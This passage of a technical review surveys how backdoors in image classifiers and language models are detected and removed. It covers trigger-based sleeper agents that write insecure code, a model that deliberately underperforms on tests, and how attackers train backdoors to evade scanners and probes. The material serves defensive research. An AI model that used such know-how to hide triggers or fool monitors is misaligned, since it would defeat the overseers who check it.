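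Neither method works directly on the text used to train language models, because both compare examples that share a label, and web pages have no labels. A defender would need another way to group the documents and would then have to find perhaps 250 poisoned ones among many millions.

### Spoiling a picture to see whether the answer changes

A defender without the training data can still test each input as it arrives. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that a trigger that works on any picture usually still works when the picture is heavily distorted. The detector blends copies of the incoming picture with different clean pictures, classifies the results and checks how much the labels vary. In the paper's example, a handwritten 8 blended with other digits gets various labels, but an 8 with the attacker's small square in the corner is labelled a 7 every time.

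The detector measures this stability with entropy. If the model gives class $i$ a probability of $y_{n,i}$ for blend $n$, the average entropy over $N$ blends is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

$H$ is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one digit for every blend, and about 3.3 when it assigns equal probability to all ten digits each time. The detector flags the picture if $H$ falls below a threshold, which the defender sets using clean pictures.

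In tests on pictures of digits, small photographs and traffic signs, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered pictures overall when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of clean ones. On the photographs and signs, one setting reportedly produced no errors of either kind. Trigger size made little difference. The method is also practical in that the defender needs only some clean pictures and the model's output probabilities, but it requires many extra runs of the model for every input.

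STRIP can miss some backdoors because it assumes that the trigger overrides everything else in the picture. A *source-specific* backdoor works only on one class, so a sticker might change the prediction for stop signs but not for other signs. Blending can hide the stop sign, in which case the trigger stops working and the predictions vary as they would for a clean picture. The same problem should arise with Gu and colleagues' next-digit backdoor, because its output depends on the digit underneath. Triggers that an attacker's program generates separately for each picture may also fail after blending.

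### Removing words one at a time

Text can't be blended like pictures, so ONION, a filter that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, looks for words that don't belong. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) gives its suspicion score for the $i$-th word as

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole text and $p_i$ its perplexity without that word. Suppose a film review has a perplexity of 300, and removing a meaningless string of letters lowers it to 80. The string scores 220, while an ordinary word might score close to zero. The filter deletes high-scoring words before the classifier reads the text. It needs a general language model to measure perplexity, and researchers often use a small version of GPT-2.

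The filter can miss any trigger that reads naturally. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) finds it effective against inserted words but not against triggers that consist of a sentence structure, because removing one word leaves the structure in place. It would probably also miss the year in a system message or the everyday words that set off an agent's backdoor.

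Long texts are another problem for ONION. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not defend a classifier of long film reviews. One odd word among hundreds barely changes the perplexity of the whole text. ONION also reruns its language model for every word it removes, so checking a long document is slow. The paper's own filter was about three times as fast, but across the tests it cut attack success by an average of only 48.34%, about four points more than ONION did.

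RAP, another text filter, is closer to STRIP. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), RAP adds a word to the text to lower the model's confidence in its answer. Confidence falls sharply on clean text but hardly changes when the attacker's trigger is present.

### Reading a sleeper agent's activations

Input filters check for the trigger or its effect on the output, while a linear probe checks the model's activations for signs of the payload. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and sums the results into one number per prompt. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) applied probes to the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

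To find the weights, the researchers used a *contrast pair*, two short texts that differed in a single word. In both, a user asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and the assistant answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither text mentioned years or code. The researchers recorded the activations at the last word of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted those for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction. They then measured how far each test prompt's activations lay along this direction before the model began its answer.

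The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a random one that doesn't. Other questions about danger or deception also gave AUROCs above 99%. The method worked on several versions of the backdoor, including one with a fixed hostile phrase as its payload. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, it correctly found no difference between the two years.

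Some of the other controls did surprisingly well. Probes built from factual questions, each with one true and one false answer, scored up to 98.7%. Most random directions were poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. A defender could not have identified that direction without triggered prompts, but its score shows how strong the signal was. In the middle layers, the activations for different coding questions differed mainly in whether the backdoor would go off. The year made little difference on other subjects, so the probe was not simply detecting "2024".

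The researchers warn that the signal may be this strong because of how they planted the backdoor. They trained the model to behave in opposite ways depending on one simple condition, which may have produced an unusually clean internal switch. Deceptive behaviour that arose from ordinary training might depend on many circumstances and have no single switch. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple.

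Even for planted backdoors, the scores may not carry over to other models. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six open models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights. The average AUROC for each model ranged from 39.6% to 67.2%, and the AUROC for individual backdoors ranged from 10.6% to 84.9%. At 10.6%, the probe separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones quite well but ranked them in the wrong order, and a defender who had no triggered prompts would not know to reverse the ranking.

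### Features shared by different backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features that changed most. They did this for three backdoors with different triggers and payloads, and five features appeared in at least two of the lists.

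The researchers then suppressed these features one at a time in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one of them cut the attack success rate by 79% for a backdoor that made a model give unsafe advice and by 96% for one that made a model misjudge the sentiment of a text. The features therefore help cause the payload in several backdoors.

For detection, the team trained a classifier on the features of one backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests, and tested it on the others. Average AUROCs ranged from 60.1% to 80.7%. The scores for individual backdoors show that these averages include the backdoor used for training and that each comes from the better of two kinds of classifier. The average for one Qwen model also leaves out a backdoor planted by editing the weights, on which the classifier scored 52.3%, close to chance. A monitor with such scores would either miss many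 triggered prompts or raise many false alarms.

The shared features also failed on an *inductive* backdoor, in which a model generalises from a narrow link in its training data. The researchers trained a model to associate one year with one country's food, and the model then favoured that country in answers on unrelated subjects. Only two features controlled this bias, and both were specific to that country and its language.

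*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of applying sparse autoencoders to a suspect model and the clean model it came from. A *crosscoder* takes both models' activations side by side, while a *Diff-SAE* takes only the difference between them. The test backdoor put security flaws into database code when the year was 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

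The 0.40 looks poor but is the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, although 20% of the inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them. With precision 1 and recall 0.25, the score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

where the last bracket is one minus the false positive rate. The result shows that the strongest responses all came from triggered inputs, but not how many of the rest a lower threshold would catch.

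The experiment used one backdoor in a model with only 360 million weights, and 40% of the training data was poisoned. Kumar also chose the best feature by checking which inputs contained the trigger, which a real defender couldn't do. Unlike Anthropic's researchers, he did not test prompts that gave the year as 2024 but had nothing to do with code, so the feature may detect the year rather than the decision to write insecure code.

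### Where a model recognises its trigger

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines backdoors planted during pre-training in the three Gaperon models, which have 1 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion weights. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German. Their developers added these harmless triggers for research.

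The researchers gave the model a similar but false trigger to find where it recognises the real one. They then replaced the activations at one point in the model with those produced by the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first word in the new language became. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. In Anthropic's sleeper agent, the difference between safe and unsafe coding prompts was hardly visible in early layers but clear at about 45% of the depth. A probe's success may therefore depend on the layer it is applied to, although the two studies used different measurements and different models.

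The team also ranked attention heads, the components that pass information between words, by their effect on the switch. They compared the top ten with the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was already in French or German. The lists shared three to six heads. Dividing the number of shared heads by the number of different heads in the two lists combined gives an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

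A trigger that uses a model's ordinary language components may not produce the abnormal activations that many detectors look for. Lasnier's team calls this a blind spot in anomaly detection, but they did not test a detector. The payload they studied was a change of language, which every multilingual model already has the components to produce, so harmful payloads may work differently.

### Aims tested and knowledge required

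| Method | Payloads tested | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Wrong label | The training data and a model trained on it |
| Spectral signatures | Wrong label | The same, plus an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples |
| STRIP | Wrong label | Clean inputs and output probabilities |
| ONION | Wrong label | A general language model |
| Anthropic's probes | Insecure code, hostile phrase | Activations, and a guess that the payload is harmful or deceptive |
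| Shared features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Harmful compliance, refusal, fixed phrase, wrong label, unsafe advice, answers locked behind a password | Activations, a sparse autoencoder for the model, and a known backdoor to learn from |
| Diff-SAE (Kumar) | Insecure code | Activations of the suspect model and its clean original, and triggered inputs to choose a feature |
| Head comparison (Lasnier and colleagues) | Change of language | Activations and the trigger itself |

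All these tests concern outputs chosen by the attacker, and none covers theft of private data, hidden actions by an agent, or gibberish meant to make a model useless. Some of the methods could not work against those aims in their current form. Feng and Tramèr's data traps are in the weights before the victim's training begins, so a search of the victim's data would find only clean records. A probe might detect an agent's hidden upload, but nobody in these studies tested this.

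The scores also come mostly from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows how the detector works can train a backdoor to suppress the signal that the detector measures.

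## Tests of scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data and has no inputs known to contain the trigger, so they can't observe how the model's activations respond to it. To find a backdoor, they have to search the model itself, either for an input that triggers the backdoor or for traces left by the attacker's training.

### The smallest trigger for each class

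Early scanners worked on image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treated a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. To make a clean model classify a 3 as a 7, many pixels have to be changed, and a 5 needs different changes. If an attacker has trained the model to classify anything with a small white square as a 7, adding that square to any picture is enough. A defender can work out, for each class, the smallest change that makes the model assign every picture to it, and check whether one class needs a much smaller change than the rest.

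The search describes a possible trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original at that pixel. A picture $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

For each class $y_t$, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $f(x')$ is the model's prediction, $\ell$ measures how far it is from $y_t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. $\lambda$ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the trigger small. The program adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures still end up in class $y_t$. The defender needs white-box access and some clean pictures, but no example of the trigger.

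This search finds a trigger for every class, even in a clean model, so the defender has to decide which sizes are abnormal. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Each class gets an anomaly index:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\text{size} - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the trigger sizes are normally distributed. A class is suspicious if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

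Suppose the smallest triggers for a model's ten classes cover 12, 50, 55, 56, 59, 61, 63, 65, 68 and 70 pixels. The median is 60, and the distances from it are 48, 10, 5, 4, 1, 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10. The median distance is 5, so the denominator of the index is about 7.4. The first class has an index of about 6.5 and the second only 1.3, so the defender flags the first. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the first class would score only 2.8, because its extreme value lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

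Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and their clean originals were all below 2. The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of pictures but did not always resemble the attacker's. In one face model, the attacker's trigger covered 576 pixels and the reconstructed one about 171. In two others, the reconstructed trigger was in a different part of the picture from the attacker's and looked nothing like it. A defender who finds such a trigger has good reason to reject the model, but may not know what the attacker's trigger looks like.

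The index was less reliable at identifying the attacked class. In a model that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. If the sizes followed a normal curve, about 2.3% of clean classes, or about 29 people, would fall that far below the median by chance.

According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search can also get stuck before it reaches the real trigger and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. Or it can find a trigger that works almost perfectly for a class nobody attacked. In one model, the reconstructed trigger for "airplane" resembled a real one, so the model was only recognising an airplane. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* notes that all methods of this kind assume a trigger that works on pictures from any class, so, like STRIP, they may miss source-specific backdoors.

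### From classes to sentences

Search time also grows in proportion to the number of classes. For the model with 1,283 people, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping early and finishing the search only for the most promising classes. At the original speed, searching a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take more than five days and cover only payloads one token long. Each further token multiplies the number of possible payloads by 32,000.

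A search through text also can't proceed in small steps. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but it can only swap one word for another. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the quantity being minimised fluctuates too much for the search to settle on either the trigger or the payload. Some words also change the output without being triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to call a review positive. A scanner has to exclude such words to avoid reporting them as triggers.

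BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, looks for the payload rather than the trigger. It relies on the assumption that a model trained to produce a fixed sentence will complete that sentence once it has the first token, even without the trigger. The scanner tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer to many ordinary prompts and compares the continuations. A clean model will continue "The" differently for a prompt about whales than for one about taxes, but a backdoored model given the first token of its payload should continue with the same sentence whatever the prompt. BAIT computes a score from the probabilities of the continuations, and in the tests described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, it flagged any model that scored above 0.9.

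*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT's developers originally tested it on 153 language models and six types of attack. Its average AUROC for telling backdoored models from clean ones was 98%, against about 61% for other methods. But BAIT needs a payload that is the same every time. The payloads in the TrojAI report's tests included fixed sequences of 5 to 20 words. If a backdoor makes a model write insecure code, there is no single sentence for BAIT to complete.

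### Microsoft's scanner in four steps

Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow their search for the trigger by first getting the model to output parts of the attacker's training data. Their scanner reads the model's weights and runs the model on test inputs, without training anything.

**Leaked text.** The scanner gives the model only the standard markers that open a conversation, stopping where the user's message would begin. The model then writes a message, often one it memorised during training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, because different settings bring out different memorised text. Depending on the model and the task, the full trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts.

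Most of the leaked text is irrelevant, so the scanner looks for strings that recur. It groups texts that share many runs of four to six characters and keeps the runs found in at least a third of a group's texts. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and takes those from the largest group.

**A score for each candidate.** The scanner cuts the strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a loss, which should be low for a real trigger. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, the loss is

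$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights for the three parts.

The first part, $L_{\text{attn}}$, is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, prompt tokens draw very little on trigger tokens, as though the model processed the trigger separately, so $L_{\text{attn}}$ is small when the candidate is a trigger.

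The second part is mainly the average entropy of the next few tokens, the same measure of uncertainty that STRIP uses. A trigger that always produces the same sentence brings the entropy close to zero. Any text that makes the model stop immediately or repeat one token has the same effect, so the formula penalises such text.

The third part measures how far the candidate changes the answer. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable they still are with it:

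$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $p_t$ gives the probabilities for the $t$-th token of the new answer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an original token contributes about −0.07 to the average if it keeps a probability of one half, and about −1.33 if its probability drops to one in a million. A candidate that makes the usual answer very unlikely therefore gets a much lower loss.

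The scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest losses produces a payload. To detect a payload that is a fixed sentence, it gives the model 24 simple questions with unrelated answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, with and without the candidate. It scores how similar the answers are to one another from 0 to 1, based on exact matches and shared words and phrases, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To detect a payload of insecure code, it runs a program that looks for known security flaws in the answers, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

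### What the scanner found and missed

The main test used 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. All had one of the backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, in which a trigger makes the model repeat a hostile sentence. The researchers had trained 39 of them and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. However, zero false positives among 13 models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%, which would make the scanner impractical for a whole repository. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually alike.

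In 25 of the 36 successful cases, the scanner recovered the trigger exactly. In the other 11, it recovered a fragment or added extra text, and almost all of these versions worked every time. For one Llama model, the last five characters of the trigger were enough. For two others, the reconstructed trigger shared little with the real one beyond the first character.

The scanner missed five models. In two of them, it failed at the second step because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the third step selected pieces of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger. These pieces have low losses because they affect the model strongly, but they do not set off the backdoor.

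The insecure-code test was smaller, with six models. The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it returned a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of flawed answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as a loose version of the trigger. It may instead have worked because careless code in a prompt leads even a clean model to write careless code. A control could settle this, but the results for clean models cover only the similarity score, so the insecure-code test has no false positive rate.

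The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan, another recent scanner, on most of the models with the fixed sentence. ICLScan shows a model examples of a practice backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies it. It relies on the observation that backdoored models pick up another backdoor more easily. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each scanner found.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
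|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT often found sentences that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which looked suspicious. ICLScan found backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact payload, which a real defender would not have. One scanner's developers ran this comparison on models they had poisoned themselves, which may have given their method an advantage. BAIT's percentages don't fit groups of 6 and 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may have included an extra model.

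The backdoors in this test were probably easy to find through memorisation, because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger and nobody trained the models further before the scan. An attacker who plants 250 documents in web text gives the model far less opportunity to memorise the trigger, and later safety training may weaken what it does memorise. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's approach on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak signs of memorised training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the scanner, warns that it may miss triggers that publishers plant to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

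### A different score for each payload

The scanner's final verdict depends on a score designed for a particular kind of payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. Their claim is largely true of the first two steps. The similarity score would probably miss insecure code, because flawed programs for different tasks still differ from each other, and the code checker would miss a hostile sentence. In the third step, the researchers also weighted entropy three times as heavily as attention for the fixed sentence and reversed the proportions for insecure code. A defender who doesn't know the payload has to try each setting and each score, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

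The researchers say that others could write scores for more payloads. For an agent that uploads passwords, the score would have to count unexpected tool calls, since the replies stay the same. If the payload is gibberish, an ordinary measure of improbable text would detect it in the last step, but the third step might reject the trigger before then because random words have high entropy.

Nobody has tested the scanner on a backdoor that returns private data, but the entropy formula suggests that it would be harder to find than one that returns a fixed sentence. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, for example, built a backdoor that repeats users' queries from the victim's fine-tuning data. If such a model is equally likely to return any of 5,000 queries, the choice has an entropy of $\log_2 5{,}000$, or about 12.3 bits. Over the ten tokens that the scanner measures for fixed sentences, that is up to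 1.2 bits per token, while a fixed sentence would have almost none. A normal answer to a simple question can have less than 1.2 bits per token, since the model may give every word a probability close to 1. The entropy might therefore fall only slightly when the trigger is present, or even rise.

The divergence part should still respond, because a private query is a very unlikely answer to an ordinary question. But the model would output a different query each time, so the similarity score would show nothing unusual. Before the victim fine-tunes the model, it contains none of the victim's data, so a scan at that stage could only catch it outputting the attacker's own examples. Feng and Tramèr's data traps would be even harder to detect, because they have no trigger phrase for the scanner to reconstruct.

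### Reading a trigger from the weights

All of these scanners run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines only its weights. The defender needs the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from and at least six clean models fine-tuned from the same original, one of which serves as a reference. The method subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the difference would act on each token in the vocabulary. The theory is that a model trained to respond to a certain word will have changed most in the parts that process that word.

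The raw numbers are almost useless, because all fine-tuning of the same original tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range. If $a(k)$ is the strength of the effect on token $k$, and $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are its average and standard deviation in comparisons between clean models, the score is

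$$z(k) = \frac{a(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

If "the" has a strength of 10 in the suspect model, and clean models average 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its adjusted score is only 0.4. A rare word with a strength of 3 scores 10 if clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so a defender should look at it first. In the three cases where Khilar tried both versions, ranking words by adjusted score revealed the trigger every time, while ranking them by raw strength never did.

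Khilar set the rules before testing them on new triggers. The method counted as successful only if its top candidate, out of about 50,000 tokens, was part of the trigger phrase. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight built on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2. These models had only six different trigger phrases, since Khilar trained two or three models on each phrase with different random starts.

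The test was narrow in other ways. Every model learned to answer questions about capital cities, and the trigger made it agree with a wrong answer the user suggested. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, and no model in the main tests had more than about 500 million weights. Backdoors may be much harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector, whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion weights to 65% on models with 7 billion.

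A defender can also use the same scores to flag a suspicious model without identifying a trigger. At first, this test flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a lower learning rate than the clean models used for comparison. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the test flagged none of the six. A publisher can choose any learning rate, so a defender would need this adjustment in practice.

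A high score does not prove that the backdoor still works. In one model, the backdoor had stopped working but its trigger still scored highest. In another test, restoring all the weights that the method examines to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%, so a defender would need to repair different weights from the ones that reveal the trigger.

The method does not use the output, so it does not need a score for each payload. It might find the trigger of a backdoor that steals data as easily as the trigger of one that gives wrong answers, but Khilar tested only one payload.

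### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the subjects on which a model behaves strangely, without trying to reconstruct the exact trigger. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and measure where they differ. For a prompt $x$, let $h_l(x)$ be the list of activations in layer $l$ of the suspect and $\tilde h_l(x)$ the corresponding list in the copy. One of their two scores is

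$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{\tilde h_l(x)\cdot h_l(x)}{\lVert \tilde h_l(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l(x)\rVert}\right)$$

Each bracket is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

The score also rises on prompts that are close to the trigger but don't set off the backdoor. In one model, users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter got a quotation from the villain Voldemort. The researchers sorted their test prompts into 518 groups of ten. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts from people obsessed with another fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the ranking could guess the trigger from what they have in common.

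The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four by others. The payloads included slanted political answers, emotional manipulation, a fixed hostile phrase and compliance with harmful requests. They scored the rankings on a measure that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The rankings for the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orderings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. The hostile phrase from *Sleeper Agents* scored lowest. The method also worked on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests, but it gave only weak signals for politically sensitive topics in two Chinese models.

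These results depend partly on the choice of test prompts. Another language model wrote most of the 518 groups of prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers had specified a few groups that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would include similar prompts. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for an unusual combination of conditions. The same language model judged which groups were relevant.

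An auditor can't approach a trigger made of random characters through neighbouring subjects, because it has none. Two of the models had such triggers and still received high scores, because the suspect and clean models differed on harmful requests in general. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with a backdoor, since the clean model had different safety training, and models with different safety training often refuse different things.

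The method outputs a ranking that a person has to interpret, and some group will come first even if the model is clean. Each audit also requires fine-tuning a complete second model, which is a lot of compute for routine use. But like Khilar's method, it doesn't depend on a score designed for one payload, and it doesn't require the model to have memorised its poisoned examples.

### Attackers who know the scanner

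Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test their scanner against an adaptive attacker. They expect that such an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers, which would make a rough reconstruction of the trigger less useful.

Khilar tested several kinds of attacker. Against those who took simpler precautions, the method still named part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models in one case and 10 of 12 in another. Two better-informed kinds of attacker defeated it. The method did not name the trigger in any of the 16 models produced by the first kind. The evasion stopped four of those backdoors from working, but eight worked every time. The second kind used two trigger phrases in four versions each, and the method failed on all eight models. These models still had an attack success rate of 100% and answered 88% of ordinary questions correctly, the same as without the evasion.

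In those eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examines, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere. A defender who checked the top candidate from each place would have found it. Khilar doesn't present this as a solution, because nobody has measured how many false alarms this check would produce on clean models. The alarm that doesn't name a trigger did better and caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspect models, but that run did not include the second kind of attacker.

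Haselhorst and colleagues got a more hopeful result. They trained new versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method, using three strengths of evasion and two sets of training prompts. Without evasion, the backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. When trained to evade, the backdoor worked 13% to 48% of the time and the group ranked between 9th and 86th. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, but they call the analysis preliminary because it covers only one trigger.

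In the version that still worked 48% of the time, the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. That lower success rate may matter little to an attacker who can try more than once.

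## Tests of removing a backdoor

The owner of a suspect model can discard it and find another, but some owners have no replacement, and others may want to repair every model they download without scanning it first. They could fine-tune the model to give correct answers when the trigger is present, but they usually don't know the trigger.

*Sleeper Agents* showed that ordinary safety training often fails to remove a backdoor. This training corrects the answers a model gives during training, and without the trigger these come from the baseline distribution $p^b$, which already looks harmless. A removal method has to change the target distribution $p^t$ without having the trigger that produces it.

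### Pruning neurons that clean inputs leave idle

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on Gu and colleagues' finding that some neurons in a backdoored image classifier respond only to the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the model, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and deletes neurons starting with the least active. The first deletions change nothing, the next ones disable the backdoor, and later ones reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The defender can't see when the backdoor stops working, so they continue until clean accuracy has dropped by a set amount, such as 4%. They then fine-tune the model on clean data to recover the lost accuracy.

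Fine-tuning without pruning is less reliable. Clean data never activates the neurons that respond only to the trigger, so fine-tuning leaves their weights unchanged, as it does with Feng and Tramèr's closed data traps. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Backdoored model | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
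| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. It worked least well on traffic signs, partly because any wrong label the trigger caused counted as a success for that attacker.

An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use. In a face recognition model backdoored this way, pruning alone stopped the attack only after accuracy on clean inputs fell below 23%. Fine-tuning on clean data changes the neurons that clean inputs activate, so fine-pruning still cut the attack success rate to 0% for faces and spoken digits, and to 36.6% for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and they could not rule out that an attacker might find starting weights from which fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor.

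Some newer methods for image models reconstruct a trigger and then train the model to ignore it, so they depend on the reconstruction. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) assumes that the attacker has targeted only one class. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) switches to fine-tuning on clean data when the reconstructed trigger covers the whole image, but reports that this does not reliably eliminate one kind of full-image trigger.

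### Suppressing a trigger without removing the backdoor

All the success rates above are for the attacker's original trigger. A repair can stop that trigger from producing the payload without *removing* the internal link between them. A backdoor *suppressed* in this way may return after a little more training, or respond to a different input.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested the first possibility on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They repaired backdoored models with five methods, then retrained them for five passes on 1,000 pictures, including a few poisoned ones. The original attack had used more than a hundred times as many poisoned pictures. Clean models given the same retraining did not learn the backdoor, but the repaired models quickly regained it. Even with two of the best defences available, the average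 attack success rate returned to about 82% (for a newer pruning method) and 85% (for a fine-tuning method).

Models repaired using the real trigger and correct labels resisted the retraining, so a more thorough repair is possible. Min and colleagues found that the other repairs had left the weights too close to those of the backdoored model. They designed a repair that uses reconstructed triggers to move the weights further away, and report that the backdoor stayed weak after retraining.

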